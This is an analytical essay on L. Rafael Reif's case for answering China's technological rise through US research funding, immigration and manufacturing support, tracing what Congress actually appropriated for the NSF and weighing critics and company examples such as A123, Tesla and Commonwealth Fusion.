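# L. Rafael Reif on Technology Competition with China

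## Who Reif is and what he argued in 2018

L. Rafael Reif is a Venezuelan-born electrical engineer who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2012 to 2022. He has argued in newspapers, in the journal Foreign Affairs and before Congress that the United States should answer China's technological rise mainly by investing in its own research, talent and industry. His best-known statement of that view is "China's Challenge Is America's Opportunity", an essay the New York Times published on August 8, 2018, in the early weeks of the US-China trade war.

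### Career and institutional interest

Reif earned his first degree at the Universidad de Carabobo in Venezuela and researched computer chip manufacturing, according to MIT's faculty profile, *Prof. L Rafael Reif*. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he received a doctorate from Stanford in 1979, joined MIT in 1980, and became provost (chief academic officer) in 2005 and president in 2012. Reif, whose own career is an example of the immigration policy he recommends, said in NPR's *Former MIT President Says Trump's Immigration Policies Are Hurting Innovation* (2025) that he came to the United States to work with the most talented people in the places doing the most advanced research.

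He also led an institution that depends on federal money. According to MIT (2019), federal agencies paid for about $454 million, or 62 percent, of the $731.5 million that MIT spent on campus research in fiscal year 2018. Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded national-security research center that MIT runs, brought in another $981 million, or 27 percent of MIT's operating revenue, while tuition brought in 10 percent. When Reif asked Washington to spend more on university research, he was asking for money that his employer would receive. This does not make him wrong, and few people have seen the system more closely, but his claims about the returns on such research need support from people with less at stake.

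When the NPR interviewer asked whether rich universities could pay for more of this research themselves, Reif replied that public funds provide about $60 billion a year for academic research, while all American university endowments together pay out about $30 billion, half of it for financial aid. His argument holds for universities as a group but is weaker for MIT. MIT's investments contributed $832 million to its operations in 2018, nearly twice what federal agencies paid for research on its campus, although MIT was already spending that money on other things.

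Reif has since also acquired ties to the chip industry. VectorShift's *L. Rafael Reif* lists him as a director of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC since 2021 and as co-chair of an advisory board at Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The TSMC post came too late to influence the 2018 essay, but it is relevant to his later advice about semiconductors.

### The research system he defends

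Government funding for laboratories like MIT's grew out of the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, spent nearly half a billion dollars on contracts with companies and universities. Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, lists MIT first among the office's four largest contractors. The work led to tactical radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb, and it persuaded many officials that science needed public money in peacetime too.

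Bush (1945) supplied the reasoning in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to the president. He described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends" that yields general knowledge of nature. He called this knowledge "scientific capital" and argued that new products draw on it. Nobody can predict which investigation will turn out to be useful, so a company under commercial pressure has little reason to pay for one. Universities give researchers the freedom to follow uncertain leads, and they also train the next generation. Bush concluded that the government should pay for basic research and that universities and research institutes should keep control of it.

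Congress took five years to act on the report. In 1950 it created the National Science Foundation (NSF), the first federal agency devoted solely to supporting basic research and education across the sciences, and gave it $225,000 for its first year. By then the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 percent of federal research and development (R&D) spending, and the National Institutes of Health were taking over medical research. The NSF never became the single patron that Bush wanted. In 2018, according to MIT's accounts, it still paid for only 11 percent of the school's campus research, less than either the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services.

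After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Congress nearly tripled the National Science Foundation's budget, to $133 million for fiscal 1959. Advocates of science funding have been able to cite that precedent ever since. In his 2018 essay, Reif similarly argues that a rival's technical success is a reason to spend more at home.

Bush's reasoning has critics. Physics Today's *Worth of basic science attacked as a mere "myth"* (2015) summarizes a Wall Street Journal essay from the same year in which the writer Matt Ridley called it an "article of faith" that science would go unfunded without government and that growth would then stop. Bush's sharp line between basic and applied work has also blurred. France Córdova, then director of the NSF, wrote in a foreword to the 75th-anniversary edition of Bush's report that many university researchers now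 work across the whole range from discovery to application. Some do what Córdova and others call use-inspired basic research, which is work at the frontier of science chosen because it could remove a particular practical obstacle.

### The case for science before China moved to the center

Reif was asking for more federal research money well before he tied the request to China. In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election, he published *The Dividends of Funding Basic Science* in the Wall Street Journal. Trump had promised to rebuild roads and airports, and Reif called basic science an "invisible infrastructure" that needed the same attention. He wrote that industry paid for 69 percent of American R&D but preferred development work with quick returns and did little fundamental science. Near the end, he briefly mentioned China, writing that it would overshadow all US government R&D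 spending within a decade, according to MIT News' *President Reif calls for renewed national commitment to support basic science*.

One statistic in that essay is almost certainly mislabeled. Reif wrote that federal spending on basic research exceeded 2 percent of GDP at its height in the 1970s and had fallen to 0.78 percent by 2014. But Reif's *How to maintain America's edge* (2017), published in Foreign Affairs three months later, put all federal R&D at 1.9 percent of GDP in 1964, the height of the space race, and at less than half of that in 2017. Basic research is only part of federal R&D, so spending on it can hardly have been higher than the total. The Journal's figures make sense if they describe all federal R&D. In that case the decline is real, but it is measured from a peak that included the space program and does not show how far basic research fell.

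The Foreign Affairs essay is longer and more careful. Its main example is LIGO, a pair of observatories that detected gravitational waves after the NSF and its university partners had spent more than $1.1 billion over 40 years. No company would accept that cost or that wait. Reif reported that only about 6 percent of industry's research money goes to basic research, and that federal R&D spending fell by nearly 20 percent in constant dollars between 2009 and 2015. He discussed China in one paragraph, alongside South Korea. He wrote that China's R&D spending grew by 17 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, and that Beijing's Tsinghua University passed Stanford in US patents in 2013.

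Reif also addressed an objection that matters more when the subject is China. Scientists publish the results of basic research, so other countries can profit from discoveries that American taxpayers paid for. He answered that there is a "home-court advantage" because start-ups stay near the university laboratories they came from, and larger companies move in beside them, as biotechnology firms did around MIT in Kendall Square. One neighborhood is weak evidence for a national rule. Bush's report also contains a counterexample, since he credited nineteenth-century American industry with great advances built largely on European discoveries. Bush thought that such borrowing no longer worked by 1945. If it works today, American spending on basic research helps Chinese firms too.

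### The essay of August 2018

By the summer of 2018, Washington was arguing more about China's methods than about its science. In 2015, the Chinese government had announced Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten high-technology sectors, including semiconductors, and to rely less on imports and foreign firms. American officials and analysts objected to how China pursued these goals; one contributor to ChinaFile's *Should the U.S. Start a Trade War with China over Tech?* (2018) listed online spying, pressure on foreign firms to share their technology, takeovers of Western companies with government backing, and efforts to bring researchers back to China. The Trump administration responded with tariffs. A month into the trade war, according to *Protecting America's Technology Industry From China* (2018), each country was close to taxing another $16 billion of the other's goods, and the United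 States was preparing tariffs on a further $200 billion.

Reif began by accepting complaints about China's restricted market access, tax breaks for exporters and theft of intellectual property, and he wanted strong and decisive action against these practices. But he thought it a mistake to expect "an aggressive defense alone" to stop China's technological progress or secure America's, as quoted in MIT News' *President Reif urges "farsighted national strategy" to address China competition*.

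His reason was that China no longer depends on copying. He wrote that it is "not an innovation also-ran" (quoted in *China's Challenge Is America's Opportunity* by the AAU, an association of research universities). *MIT president urges U.S. to not merely react to China* (Nelson, 2018) lists his examples. The internet company Alibaba was competing with Google in quantum computing. Huawei led in 5G mobile networks and outspent its rivals Nokia and Ericsson on R&D by two and a half times. The Fuxing bullet train, which Chinese engineers designed and built, was the fastest in regular service. Reif also counted China among the leaders in mobile payment and in face and speech recognition, and pointed to its bold investments in biotechnology and space.

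A fast train and a popular payment system are evidence of good engineering and quick adoption, which a country can achieve without leading in basic science. Quantum computing is closer to the kind of research that Reif wanted to fund, and there he described a contest still under way. Google pulled ahead first, announcing in 2019 that it had achieved "quantum supremacy", meaning that its machine had done a calculation no conventional computer could finish in a reasonable time. A Chinese professor whom Fortune (2019) cites put his country three to five years behind. In December 2020, little more than a year after Google's announcement, a team from a public university in Hefei, rather than from Alibaba, made the same claim, as Chang recounts for a Chinese business school. In quantum computing, Reif was right that China was a serious competitor, though it was not yet in front.

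If China can innovate by itself, then ending theft and unfair trade, "even if fully effective", would not return the United States to unquestioned leadership. Reif therefore asked for a "farsighted national strategy" in place of mere reaction. Allen (2018), in *How to compete with China*, sorts the recommendations into four:

- a multi-year strategy to raise research funding in key areas, which Nelson's account ties to AI in particular, and to coordinate the agencies that provide it
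- a revival of partnerships among industry, government and universities
- more investment in education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics
- an immigration policy that attracts the best people from abroad

He ended by warning that if the United States only tried to "double-lock all our doors" against China, it would lock itself "into mediocrity". He preferred to treat China as a rising competitor with strengths Americans could learn from.

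The forecast in Reif's essay is more distinctive than its advice, which was not unusual in 2018. The ChinaFile contributor noted that many people already wanted the United States to "run faster" by recommitting to its own research.

### The forecast

Reif wrote that unless America responded "urgently and deliberately", China would probably be "the world's most advanced technological nation" in "not much more than a decade", and that the newest products would come from there. He applied this to fields from personal communications to business, health and security. Counting from August 2018, the forecast falls due around 2028 to 2030. (An MIT alumni page, MIT's *President Reif* (2023), says that the essay appeared "last week" in August 2023, which would move the deadline to the mid-2030s. That date is wrong. Nelson wrote about the essay on August 9, 2018, and the index of op-eds on Reif's own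 website has an entry for the day before.)

Reif's forecast is hard to score because it is conditional. He can say that the United States responded in time if China does not lead by 2030, or that the response was too weak if it does. A fair test requires first establishing what the United States did after 2018 and whether that counts as urgent and deliberate. Reif also didn't define how to measure "most advanced", and a country can lead in batteries while trailing in chips. He has since become more pessimistic. Wyoming Public Media's *Former MIT president says the US is losing the innovation race to China* (April 2026) reported his view that China is moving ahead.

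The political scientist Beckley (2018) disputed the premise in *Stop Obsessing About China*, an essay published the following month. He observed that Democrats and Republicans increasingly shared the fear of being overtaken, but argued that China would not threaten American primacy.

### What evidence can and cannot settle

Several of Reif's premises can be checked against evidence. Publications, patents and products can show whether China innovates at the frontier. Economic studies can estimate how much immigrants add to American innovation, and whether public research money produces inventions and growth that private money would not have, which Ridley disputed. Reif's claim that defense alone would fail is harder to test because nobody has tried defense alone, but the effects of particular restrictions on Chinese firms give some indication.

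Even if defense alone would fail, investment alone might fail too, and the next dollar or hour of official attention might still be better spent on stopping theft than on laboratories. Reif's premises also don't establish that more American spending would keep the United States ahead of a larger country that is also spending more. To support that claim, he relied on what he saw as American strengths: first-rate universities with long-term federal support, intellectual freedom, the rule of law, and talent from around the world.

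Other parts of the essay are value judgments. Reif assumed that the United States should lead in technology. Someone who cares mainly about American living standards might be content with second place in a world that invents more, but someone worried about war would not. Immigration also involves a value judgment. Reif saw foreign researchers mostly as a gain, while the ChinaFile contributor counted researchers who return to China among the ways that technology leaks out. Studies can estimate the size of both effects, but how much security risk to accept in exchange for the talent is a political decision.

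## Research funding for AI and chips: what Reif asked for and what Congress did

Six months after his New York Times essay, Reif applied the same argument to artificial intelligence. In *Prepare students for a future of artificial intelligence* (2019), a Financial Times op-ed, he wrote that China was reportedly spending about $1 billion a year on AI and that several European countries, Canada and South Korea were making coordinated investments. He wanted the US government to do the same, visibly and for at least a decade. The money would support young researchers, pay for their equipment and computing time, and build up research centers at universities.

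Reif also warned that AI could threaten privacy, public safety, jobs and the security of nations. As a remedy, he proposed that universities make their students "AI bilingual", so that people in every subject could use AI in their own work and technologists understood the ethical principles that should govern it. MIT was then setting up a $1 billion college of computing with this aim, and about 40 percent of MIT students were already majoring in computer science, alone or with another subject. Reif proposed no law or regulator. Education addresses such risks slowly, and it gives nobody the power to stop a company or government that ignores ethical principles.

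In February 2020, Reif told the House Ways and Means Committee that the country had no effective way to aim research at particular fields, according to MIT News' *President Reif testifies before Congress on U.S. competitiveness*. He asked for more money for AI, quantum computing and advanced communications, and for federal support for students willing to train in such fields. He also cited a "promising" proposal for a new directorate, or division, at the NSF that would run more like DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk technology. The NSF mostly relies on panels of outside scientists to judge research proposals, while DARPA's program managers pick projects themselves and can back an idea that a panel might reject.

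### Foreign students

Reif made his most specific immigration proposal in the same testimony. He said foreign students who earn a doctorate in the United States should immediately receive a green card, which lets them settle permanently. In 2022 the House passed a version of this idea, in a bill that would have exempted many doctoral graduates in science and engineering from the annual limits on green cards. Negotiators left the provision out of the final law.

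In the summer of 2020, the Trump administration announced a policy that could have kept hundreds of thousands of foreign students from studying in the United States that fall if their classes were online. MIT and Harvard sued, and the government withdrew the policy in mid-July. The Times published an op-ed by Reif that evening. MIT News' *Op-ed: International scholars are vital to American innovation and competitiveness* quotes him calling the policy "a stark misreading of our national interest" and warning that "the larger battle is far from over".

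In that op-ed, *I'm the President of M.I.T. America Needs Foreign Students* (2020), Reif recalled leaders telling him that the United States attracts the best people from everywhere because its population is so mixed, and that China would find this much harder. The anecdote suggests an advantage that a rival cannot copy just by spending more. Green cards would also cost the government far less than laboratories. Reif kept returning to the subject after he left the MIT presidency. He and the University of Pennsylvania's Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in a letter to the Washington Post that international graduate students are "one of the 21st century's most valuable resources", according to MIT News.

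### The Endless Frontier Act

In 2020, Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young and Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher introduced a bill to create the NSF directorate that Reif had recommended. The Endless Frontier Act, which had one Democratic and one Republican sponsor in each chamber, would have authorized $100 billion over five years for research and related activities. The directorate would have funded fundamental research that could advance ten technologies, including AI and quantum computing. The bill also provided for student support and for test beds where researchers could try out inventions.

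Reif defended the bill in *Is the 'endless frontier' at an end?*, published in The Hill on June 1, 2020. He wrote that the United States needed to invest more and also to "invest differently than in the past", because it was too slow at turning discoveries into products. The directorate would therefore support use-inspired basic research, which he stressed did not mean solving small technical problems. In AI, for example, researchers would look for "profoundly new approaches" that let machines learn from much smaller data sets, rather than refine existing algorithms. He argued that such a breakthrough would cancel China's immense advantage in data and reduce the pressure on Americans to give up privacy so that companies could collect more training data.

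AI has since advanced mostly by training on large data sets, the approach Reif hoped to leave behind. Four days before his op-ed appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words and word fragments, largely from the internet. GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, so machines did become better at learning from small data sets, but only after training on an enormous one. Developers then used still more data and far more computing power, and American companies kept the lead anyway. Much of the important data was public text that anyone could collect. Reif's concern about privacy suggests that he was thinking of personal data, where China's advantage turned out to matter less for these models.

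### Three objections

The example also supports a criticism that three science-policy specialists, Patrick Windham, Christopher Hill and David Cheney, made two months later. In *Improving the Endless Frontier Act*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they argued that nobody can reliably list the most valuable technologies in advance. American officials had tried to identify "critical technologies" in the 1990s and failed, partly because interest groups fought to have their favorites included. AI was then in a slump. Expert systems, the leading approach, were expensive and could solve few problems. DARPA and other agencies nevertheless funded researchers who thought that growing computer power and vast new data might one day make other methods work, and that research led to modern machine learning. The three specialists concluded that agencies should keep scanning for new ideas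 and not commit to a short list.

They also thought Reif's bill put the wrong institutions in charge. In their account, most radical new technologies of recent decades came from companies or from engineering projects funded by agencies such as DARPA and NASA. Universities contributed discoveries but are not equipped to run large engineering projects, and the NSF had almost no experience managing them. Both sides cited the internet, which Reif credited to fundamental research with a practical aim and his critics credited to an agency that also funds companies and builds prototypes. Reif later wrote in *Strong universities make for a strong United States* (2024) that universities could take over the role of Bell Labs, where researchers trying to replace bulky vacuum tubes invented the transistor. But Bell Labs belonged to a telephone company that could use the transistor in its own network,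 so the example partly supports his critics.

The critique argued that the bill was not ambitious enough about creating industries, but the three authors wanted a smaller program at the NSF. They proposed a pilot with contracts and milestones, which should "start small and ramp up only as it demonstrates success". They would have put more money into DARPA, similar agencies in other departments, and institutes that improve manufacturing. George Mason University's news item about the critique, *Does 'The Endless Frontier' Go Far Enough?*, presents all of it as a complaint that the bill did too little.

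Conservatives objected to government direction itself. By 2021 the Senate had enlarged and renamed the bill. Kim and Miller (2021) attacked the new version in *The Endless Frontier Act Is Deeply Flawed*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They argued that America's advantage over China lies in private companies that take risks, and that this advantage will fade if the federal government rewards companies for working in a few approved directions. They quoted Senator Mike Lee's warning against "trying to beat China at its own game".

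Reif's best answer to the Heritage objection was already in his 2020 op-ed. He wrote that aircraft and information technology, the industries that had benefited most from decades of federal research money, had become the country's leading exporters. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that federal research support smothers an industry, though it does not prove that the money caused the success. The objection is stronger against another part of the 2021 bill, the $52 billion for chips and 5G security, because there the government was choosing an industry to support.

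Other critics worried that science without a practical goal would be neglected. *Sci. Funding Increasingly Biased Against Basic Science*, an essay excerpted by RealClearPolicy, argued that Washington's plans for competing with China favored "technologies of the moment" and ignored the unpredictable ways in which science leads to new technology. Reif had already answered this concern in The Hill, writing that the bill would "protect and maintain" curiosity-driven research. He and Indiana University's president repeated the point in *The U.S. must not stop investing in scientific research* (2020), writing that the bill would leave the NSF's existing work alone and "create new strength in parallel". That reply holds only if total funding grows, because otherwise the money for AI has to come from something else.

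### Chips and the "IOU"

Congress passed a later version of the bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, in July 2022. That December, Reif argued in *The US can shape the future of semiconductors if Congress thinks ahead* (2022) that the act had done only half the job. New factories in Ohio, New York and Arizona would make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but they would mostly produce chips that engineers already knew how to make. The industry was also approaching physical limits on how many transistors fit on a chip and how many chips fit in a package. Getting past those limits would take fundamental advances, for which he again looked to federally funded universities. He warned that without such research, the country would still depend on other people's technology, however many factories it built.

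The law funded factories and short-range research by universities and industry. But Reif wrote that Congress had provided "nothing more than an IOU" for the science behind later generations of chips. He asked Congress to make a down payment in the spending bill it was about to pass.

Reif was by then a director of TSMC, the company building the Arizona plant, and he did not mention this in the text of the op-ed. His argument doesn't obviously serve TSMC, since he was warning that factories like the one in Arizona were not enough. Its weak point is his expectation that leadership in chip design and equipment would help attract manufacturing. He also wrote that the United States still led in both, but that its companies had lost their lead in fabrication. Good research, then, had not been enough to keep the most advanced production at home.

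### What Congress paid

The "IOU" reflects how Congress spends money. Congress first authorizes a program, setting policy and the amount the program may receive. It must then appropriate the money, normally every year, and it can appropriate much less. CRA, which represents computing researchers, explains in *U.S. Must Follow Through on NSF Funding or Risk Falling Behind Competitors* that the 2022 act authorized doubling the NSF's budget in five years but did not provide the funds.

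The table gives the results in billions of dollars. The figures through 2025, and the authorizations and request for 2026, come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The rest come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against science cuts.

| Fiscal year | Authorized | President's request | Appropriated |
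|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 2027 | 18.9 | 4.0 | undecided |

Congress did fund part of what Reif asked for. The 2023 spending bill gave the NSF about 12 percent more than the year before, but $1 billion of that was a supplement that Congress did not repeat, and the agency's funding fell 8 percent in 2024. Congress kept the 2025 budget flat, and President Trump then canceled $234 million of it meant for large research facilities. For 2026, he asked for a 57 percent cut. Congress instead cut the budget by less than 4 percent, according to the American Physical Society.

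Over those four years, Congress appropriated about $37 billion of the $62 billion it had authorized. After inflation, the NSF's 2025 budget was about 9 percent smaller than in 2020, when Reif campaigned for the Endless Frontier Act. The technology directorate, the part of the law closest to his proposal, fared worse than the agency as a whole, receiving $618 million of the $3.35 billion authorized for 2024. Congress did not intend it, but the result resembles the small trial that Windham, Hill and Cheney had recommended.

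The shortfall began before Trump. President Biden's requests for 2024 and 2025 were also billions of dollars below the authorized amounts. Congress had broken similar promises before. In 2002 it authorized $9.8 billion for the NSF in 2007, but it then appropriated only $5.9 billion. The agency's budget did not reach $9.8 billion until 2023, and then only with the one-time supplement. Reif was right to call the 2022 authorization an IOU, and given this record he had little reason to expect full funding.

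The Trump administration treated AI better than most fields in its 2026 budget request. It asked for $655 million for AI at the NSF, 3 percent more than in 2024, while proposing to cut the mathematical and physical sciences by two-thirds and research on microelectronics and semiconductors by more than half. Defenders of open-ended science had feared that the government would protect a favored technology in this way, at the expense of the research around it. The request also made little sense by Reif's reasoning, since he had pointed out that progress in AI depends on advanced chips. Congress rejected the overall cut, but its support for academic AI remained modest. Reif had asked in 2019 for computing time for researchers. For 2026, the House and Senate committees proposed $25 million and $30 million, respectively, for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers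 access to computing power.

Congress has not settled the NSF's 2027 budget. The administration again requested a 55 percent cut. In May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, as O'Toole reports in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. The Senate's November draft would provide about $8.8 billion, which is roughly the 2026 level but less than half of what the 2022 law authorized for 2027. A stopgap law keeps agencies at their 2026 levels through December 11, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

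### Defending the existing system

As the promised increases failed to arrive, Reif spent more of his time defending what universities already had. In an August 2024 Boston Globe op-ed, he complained that Congress had not funded the new directorate adequately and accused some political leaders of "a blatant contradiction" for fearing China while treating universities as the enemy. He wrote that university laboratories had pioneered AI, quantum computing and gene editing.

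By February 2025, a month into Trump's second term, Reif's priority was defending American science against cuts. Trump had signed an order calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In *Trump's cuts threaten US lead in science and technology* (2025), Reif agreed with the goal but could not see how the administration's actions would achieve it, and he warned the government not to drive scientists out. That spring he published "America's Coming Brain Drain" in Foreign Affairs and spoke to NPR about the risk to American innovation. In The Boston Globe's *MIT's Ex-President Says Universities Need a Better message* (2026), an interview from August, he criticized university presidents for mostly keeping quiet to avoid the government's anger, though he admitted that this was easy to say from outside. MIT News quotes him telling the Globe that universities have something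 that companies and national laboratories lack, "which is students".

The administration argues that the system needs rebuilding. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, made the case in July 2026 in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the president modeled on Bush's. According to Cobb (2026), in *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"*, Kratsios credits the postwar system with decades of American leadership but argues that conditions have changed and that research no longer moves in a straight line from basic science to application. In the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), he says that the country reinvented its scientific institutions after the Second World War and "must do so again today". Eos reports that he recommends directing more money to AI, working more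 closely with private industry, and dismantling and rebuilding the government's process for funding research. Others who want change argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that larger federal budgets have not produced more discovery.

Some of this is close to what Reif argued in 2020, when he wanted Washington to concentrate on key technologies, fund research differently and move ideas to market faster. He and the administration disagree about money and control. Reif wanted the new programs added to the existing ones, while the administration has twice asked Congress to cut the NSF by more than half. It also proposed changes to grant-making that would have given political appointees control over science funding. Congress paused those changes in the stopgap law, as Kovac reports in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. Kratsios's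 recommendations are still going ahead. Agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying them out and must follow them in their 2028 budget proposals, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report* (2026).

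## Public money for turning inventions into industries

Reif wants the United States to manufacture what it invents, which better-funded laboratories alone would not achieve. In *Congress Must Secure an American Manufacturing Base for Vital Tech*, a September 2023 op-ed in The Hill, he argued that other countries too often end up making what Americans invent. China dominated the production of lithium-ion batteries and solar hardware, and Taiwan made more than 90 percent of the most sophisticated chips. Reif welcomed the laws Congress had passed in 2022 to revive these industries at home, but he saw them as attempts to recover what the country had largely lost. He wanted the government to act earlier on quantum technologies, biomanufacturing and, eventually, fusion energy.

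Reif traced the problem to private investors, who generally want high returns quickly, which a new manufacturing business can rarely offer. Its founders have to build prototypes, invent a production process and spend billions on a factory that covers its costs only at enormous scale. He added that when the country loses factories, it also loses ideas, because better processes often inspire better products. The loss also hurts the armed forces, since defense orders alone are too small to keep the most capital-intensive industries up to date.

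### Tough tech and patient capital

Reif uses the term "tough tech" for products that come from science or engineering breakthroughs, take a long time to develop, and need costly factories. Companies developing these products need patient capital, meaning money from investors who do not expect a quick return.

Patient investors, who accept lower annual returns, value distant payoffs much more highly. Suppose a company has an expected payoff of $1 billion in 15 years, after allowing for the chance that it fails. An investor who requires 25 percent a year divides that sum by 1.25 fifteen times and values the payoff at about $35 million today. An investor who requires 5 percent values it at about $481 million. If the company needs $100 million now, only the second investor will provide it.

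The first investor may still be right. Venture capitalists demand high returns partly because founders' forecasts tend to be too optimistic and because they cannot withdraw their money for years. The US government can borrow at around 5 percent because taxpayers stand behind its debts, but its low borrowing rate does not make a factory safer. An agency that values projects at that rate may be ignoring real risk. Public money is easier to justify when a project brings benefits that no investor can collect, such as a supply of batteries that China cannot cut off.

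In 2015, Reif hoped to solve the problem without large-scale government funding. He wrote in a Washington Post op-ed, *A better way to deliver innovation to the world*, that venture capitalists look for returns within about five years, while technologies based on new science may take ten. He proposed "innovation orchards", where public, corporate and charitable funders would support founders until venture capital took over. He said he was not asking for government-funded innovation, because government "cannot effectively supply large-scale, long-term funding for new companies and products". ITIF, a Washington think tank, backed the idea in *Innovation Orchards* (2017), partly because it doubted that Congress would spend more on research.

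MIT created its own orchard, The Engine, in 2016. According to MIT News, The Engine aimed to raise $150 million for its first fund, including $25 million from MIT, and also offered founders affordable space and specialized equipment. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Invests in MIT The Engine* (2020) reports that it had $435 million in commitments by October 2020, which could pay for many prototypes but not for one large chip factory. The Engine spun out its investment arm as a separate firm in 2023, had 50 companies in its portfolio by 2024, and became a nonprofit in 2025.

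### The government corporation

By 2023, Reif had changed his mind about what government could do. In The Hill, he proposed a government corporation, an independent federal body that Congress would create to serve a public mission and that could earn revenue. He did not mention his earlier doubts. He was tentative the following summer, when he told a panel of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, that the country needed "possibly a new U.S. government corporation", according to *Remarks to a National Science Board Panel* (2024). In April 2026, he made the corporation a central recommendation of his Foreign Affairs essay *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026) and gave it a much wider role.

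| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Manufacture critical emerging technologies in the United States | Take critical technologies from the laboratory to the market and coordinate existing federal programs |
| Who chooses | The corporation, independently of the government | The corporation, possibly under a board with fixed terms |
| Finance | Some of the initial capital for prototypes, factories and expansion | Investments, loans and loan guarantees for the same stages |
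| Guaranteed buyers | Government contracts, as a separate policy | Purchase commitments that the corporation organizes |
| Place of production | United States | United States, or an ally if that is impossible |
| End of support | When the company is "up, running, and competing" | No stated point |

With a loan guarantee, the government must repay the lender if the company cannot, so banks will lend to a first factory they would otherwise avoid. With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a set amount once the product exists, which helps a company that can make something but has no sure customers. The board would include business leaders, investors and academics, who would serve fixed terms that do not follow the election calendar. Reif wants this protection because he thinks existing programs are piecemeal and too easy for a new administration to undo. He does not say how much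 money the corporation would need.

### A123 and the grant Reif leaves out

Reif's main example of a missed chance is A123 Systems, a battery company that came out of the laboratory of MIT professor Yet-Ming Chiang in 2001. In *America's Coming Brain Drain* (2025), he wrote that A123 was the first to commercialize a superior battery chemistry for electric cars. The American market was too undeveloped for A123 to make a profit, so it went bankrupt in 2012 and a Chinese auto-parts company bought it. Reif concluded that the United States should have supported the technology until it was viable without help.

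Reif did not mention that the federal government had funded A123. The Energy Department gave the company $6 million in 2007, according to National Geographic, and awarded it another $249 million in 2009. A123 had received about half of the larger grant when it failed. Press Herald puts the amount paid at $115.8 million, while Gardner Business Media's *A123 Won't Get Remainder of DOE Loan* gives $116 million as the amount still unpaid. Rascoe reported in *U.S. gave A123 nearly $1 million as it filed bankruptcy* that one payment of $946,830 arrived on the day of the filing. Wanxiang, a Chinese company, agreed to buy most of A123 for $257 million, roughly the amount of the full federal grant.

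The grant helped A123 build factories but could not bring it enough customers. BNN Bloomberg recounts that the company opened a factory before sales materialized, when gas prices were falling and Americans were buying large cars again. A123 also made its own mistakes and had to recall about $55 million worth of defective batteries, according to Physics Today's *US electric-vehicle battery maker goes out of business* (2012). Longer-term funding might have kept the company going until the electric-car boom, or the government might have lost the other half of the grant too.

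Chiang's account partly supports Reif. In Quartz's *An MIT professor's quest to solve the world's battery needs*, he complained that Americans wait until a start-up is in trouble and then sell it cheaply. But he also said that carmakers had told him battery factories would come to the United States if enough Americans bought electric cars. If they were right, guaranteed buyers would have helped A123 more than another factory grant.

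Boston-Power, a second Massachusetts battery company, fits Reif's argument better than A123 does because it went where patient capital was available. It applied for $100 million from the same 2009 stimulus law and did not get it. The Chinese government then offered $125 million in venture capital, cheap loans and grants, and the company started building a factory in China, according to MIT Technology Review (2011).

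### Fusion, cement and electric cars

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of The Engine's early companies, is Reif's main example of success. It makes superconducting magnets that confine the extremely hot fuel in a fusion reactor, and it had to build its own magnet factory because no suppliers existed. By Reif's account, the company has since attracted $3 billion, and Google has agreed to buy half the power from its first grid-scale plant, in Virginia. The company expects the plant to be running in the early 2030s. Commonwealth shows that early, patient investment can attract much larger sums, but not yet that it can produce a working industry. Because The Engine took the early risk, the case supports Reif's 2015 position at least as well as his current one.

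Sublime Systems, which also came through The Engine, uses electricity to make cement with lower carbon dioxide emissions. The Energy Department awarded it $87 million in 2024, half the cost of a planned plant in Holyoke, Massachusetts, but the Trump administration canceled the grant. Reif dates the cancellation to October 2025, but Kinney (2025) reported in June that it was one of 24 the department had announced at the end of May. Sublime paused the plant in December and laid off two-thirds of its remaining staff in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Cement Startup Slashes Staff After Trump Cuts Support* (2026).

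Sublime Systems (2026) announced in November that Meta had made a guaranteed multi-year commitment covering at least 180,000 tons of its cement production. Sublime said that such advance demand helps a first plant obtain financing. Meta's commitment is very similar to the purchase commitment Reif wants from the government, but it comes from a private company. Sublime has not yet built a commercial plant, so its history is better evidence that federal grants are unreliable than that they work.

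Reif's best example of a company helped by public money is Tesla. In 2010 the Energy Department lent it $465 million to develop its factory in Fremont, California, and Tesla repaid the loan with interest three years later. Reif writes that Tesla might not have survived without the loan. That is possible, though Tesla also raised $226 million by selling shares to the public in 2010.

In those years the department also backed Solyndra, a maker of unusual solar panels that received a $535 million federal loan and went bankrupt in 2011, after the price of ordinary panels collapsed. Fisker, another electric-car company, received a $529 million loan from the same program as Tesla and drew $192 million of it, most of which the government lost. A venture investor would expect such failures and judge the whole portfolio. By late 2014, the department had collected about $810 million in interest on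 its energy and vehicle loans and lost about $780 million. But much of the lending had gone to large carmakers and to solar farms with buyers already under contract, which are far less risky than the start-ups Reif has in mind.

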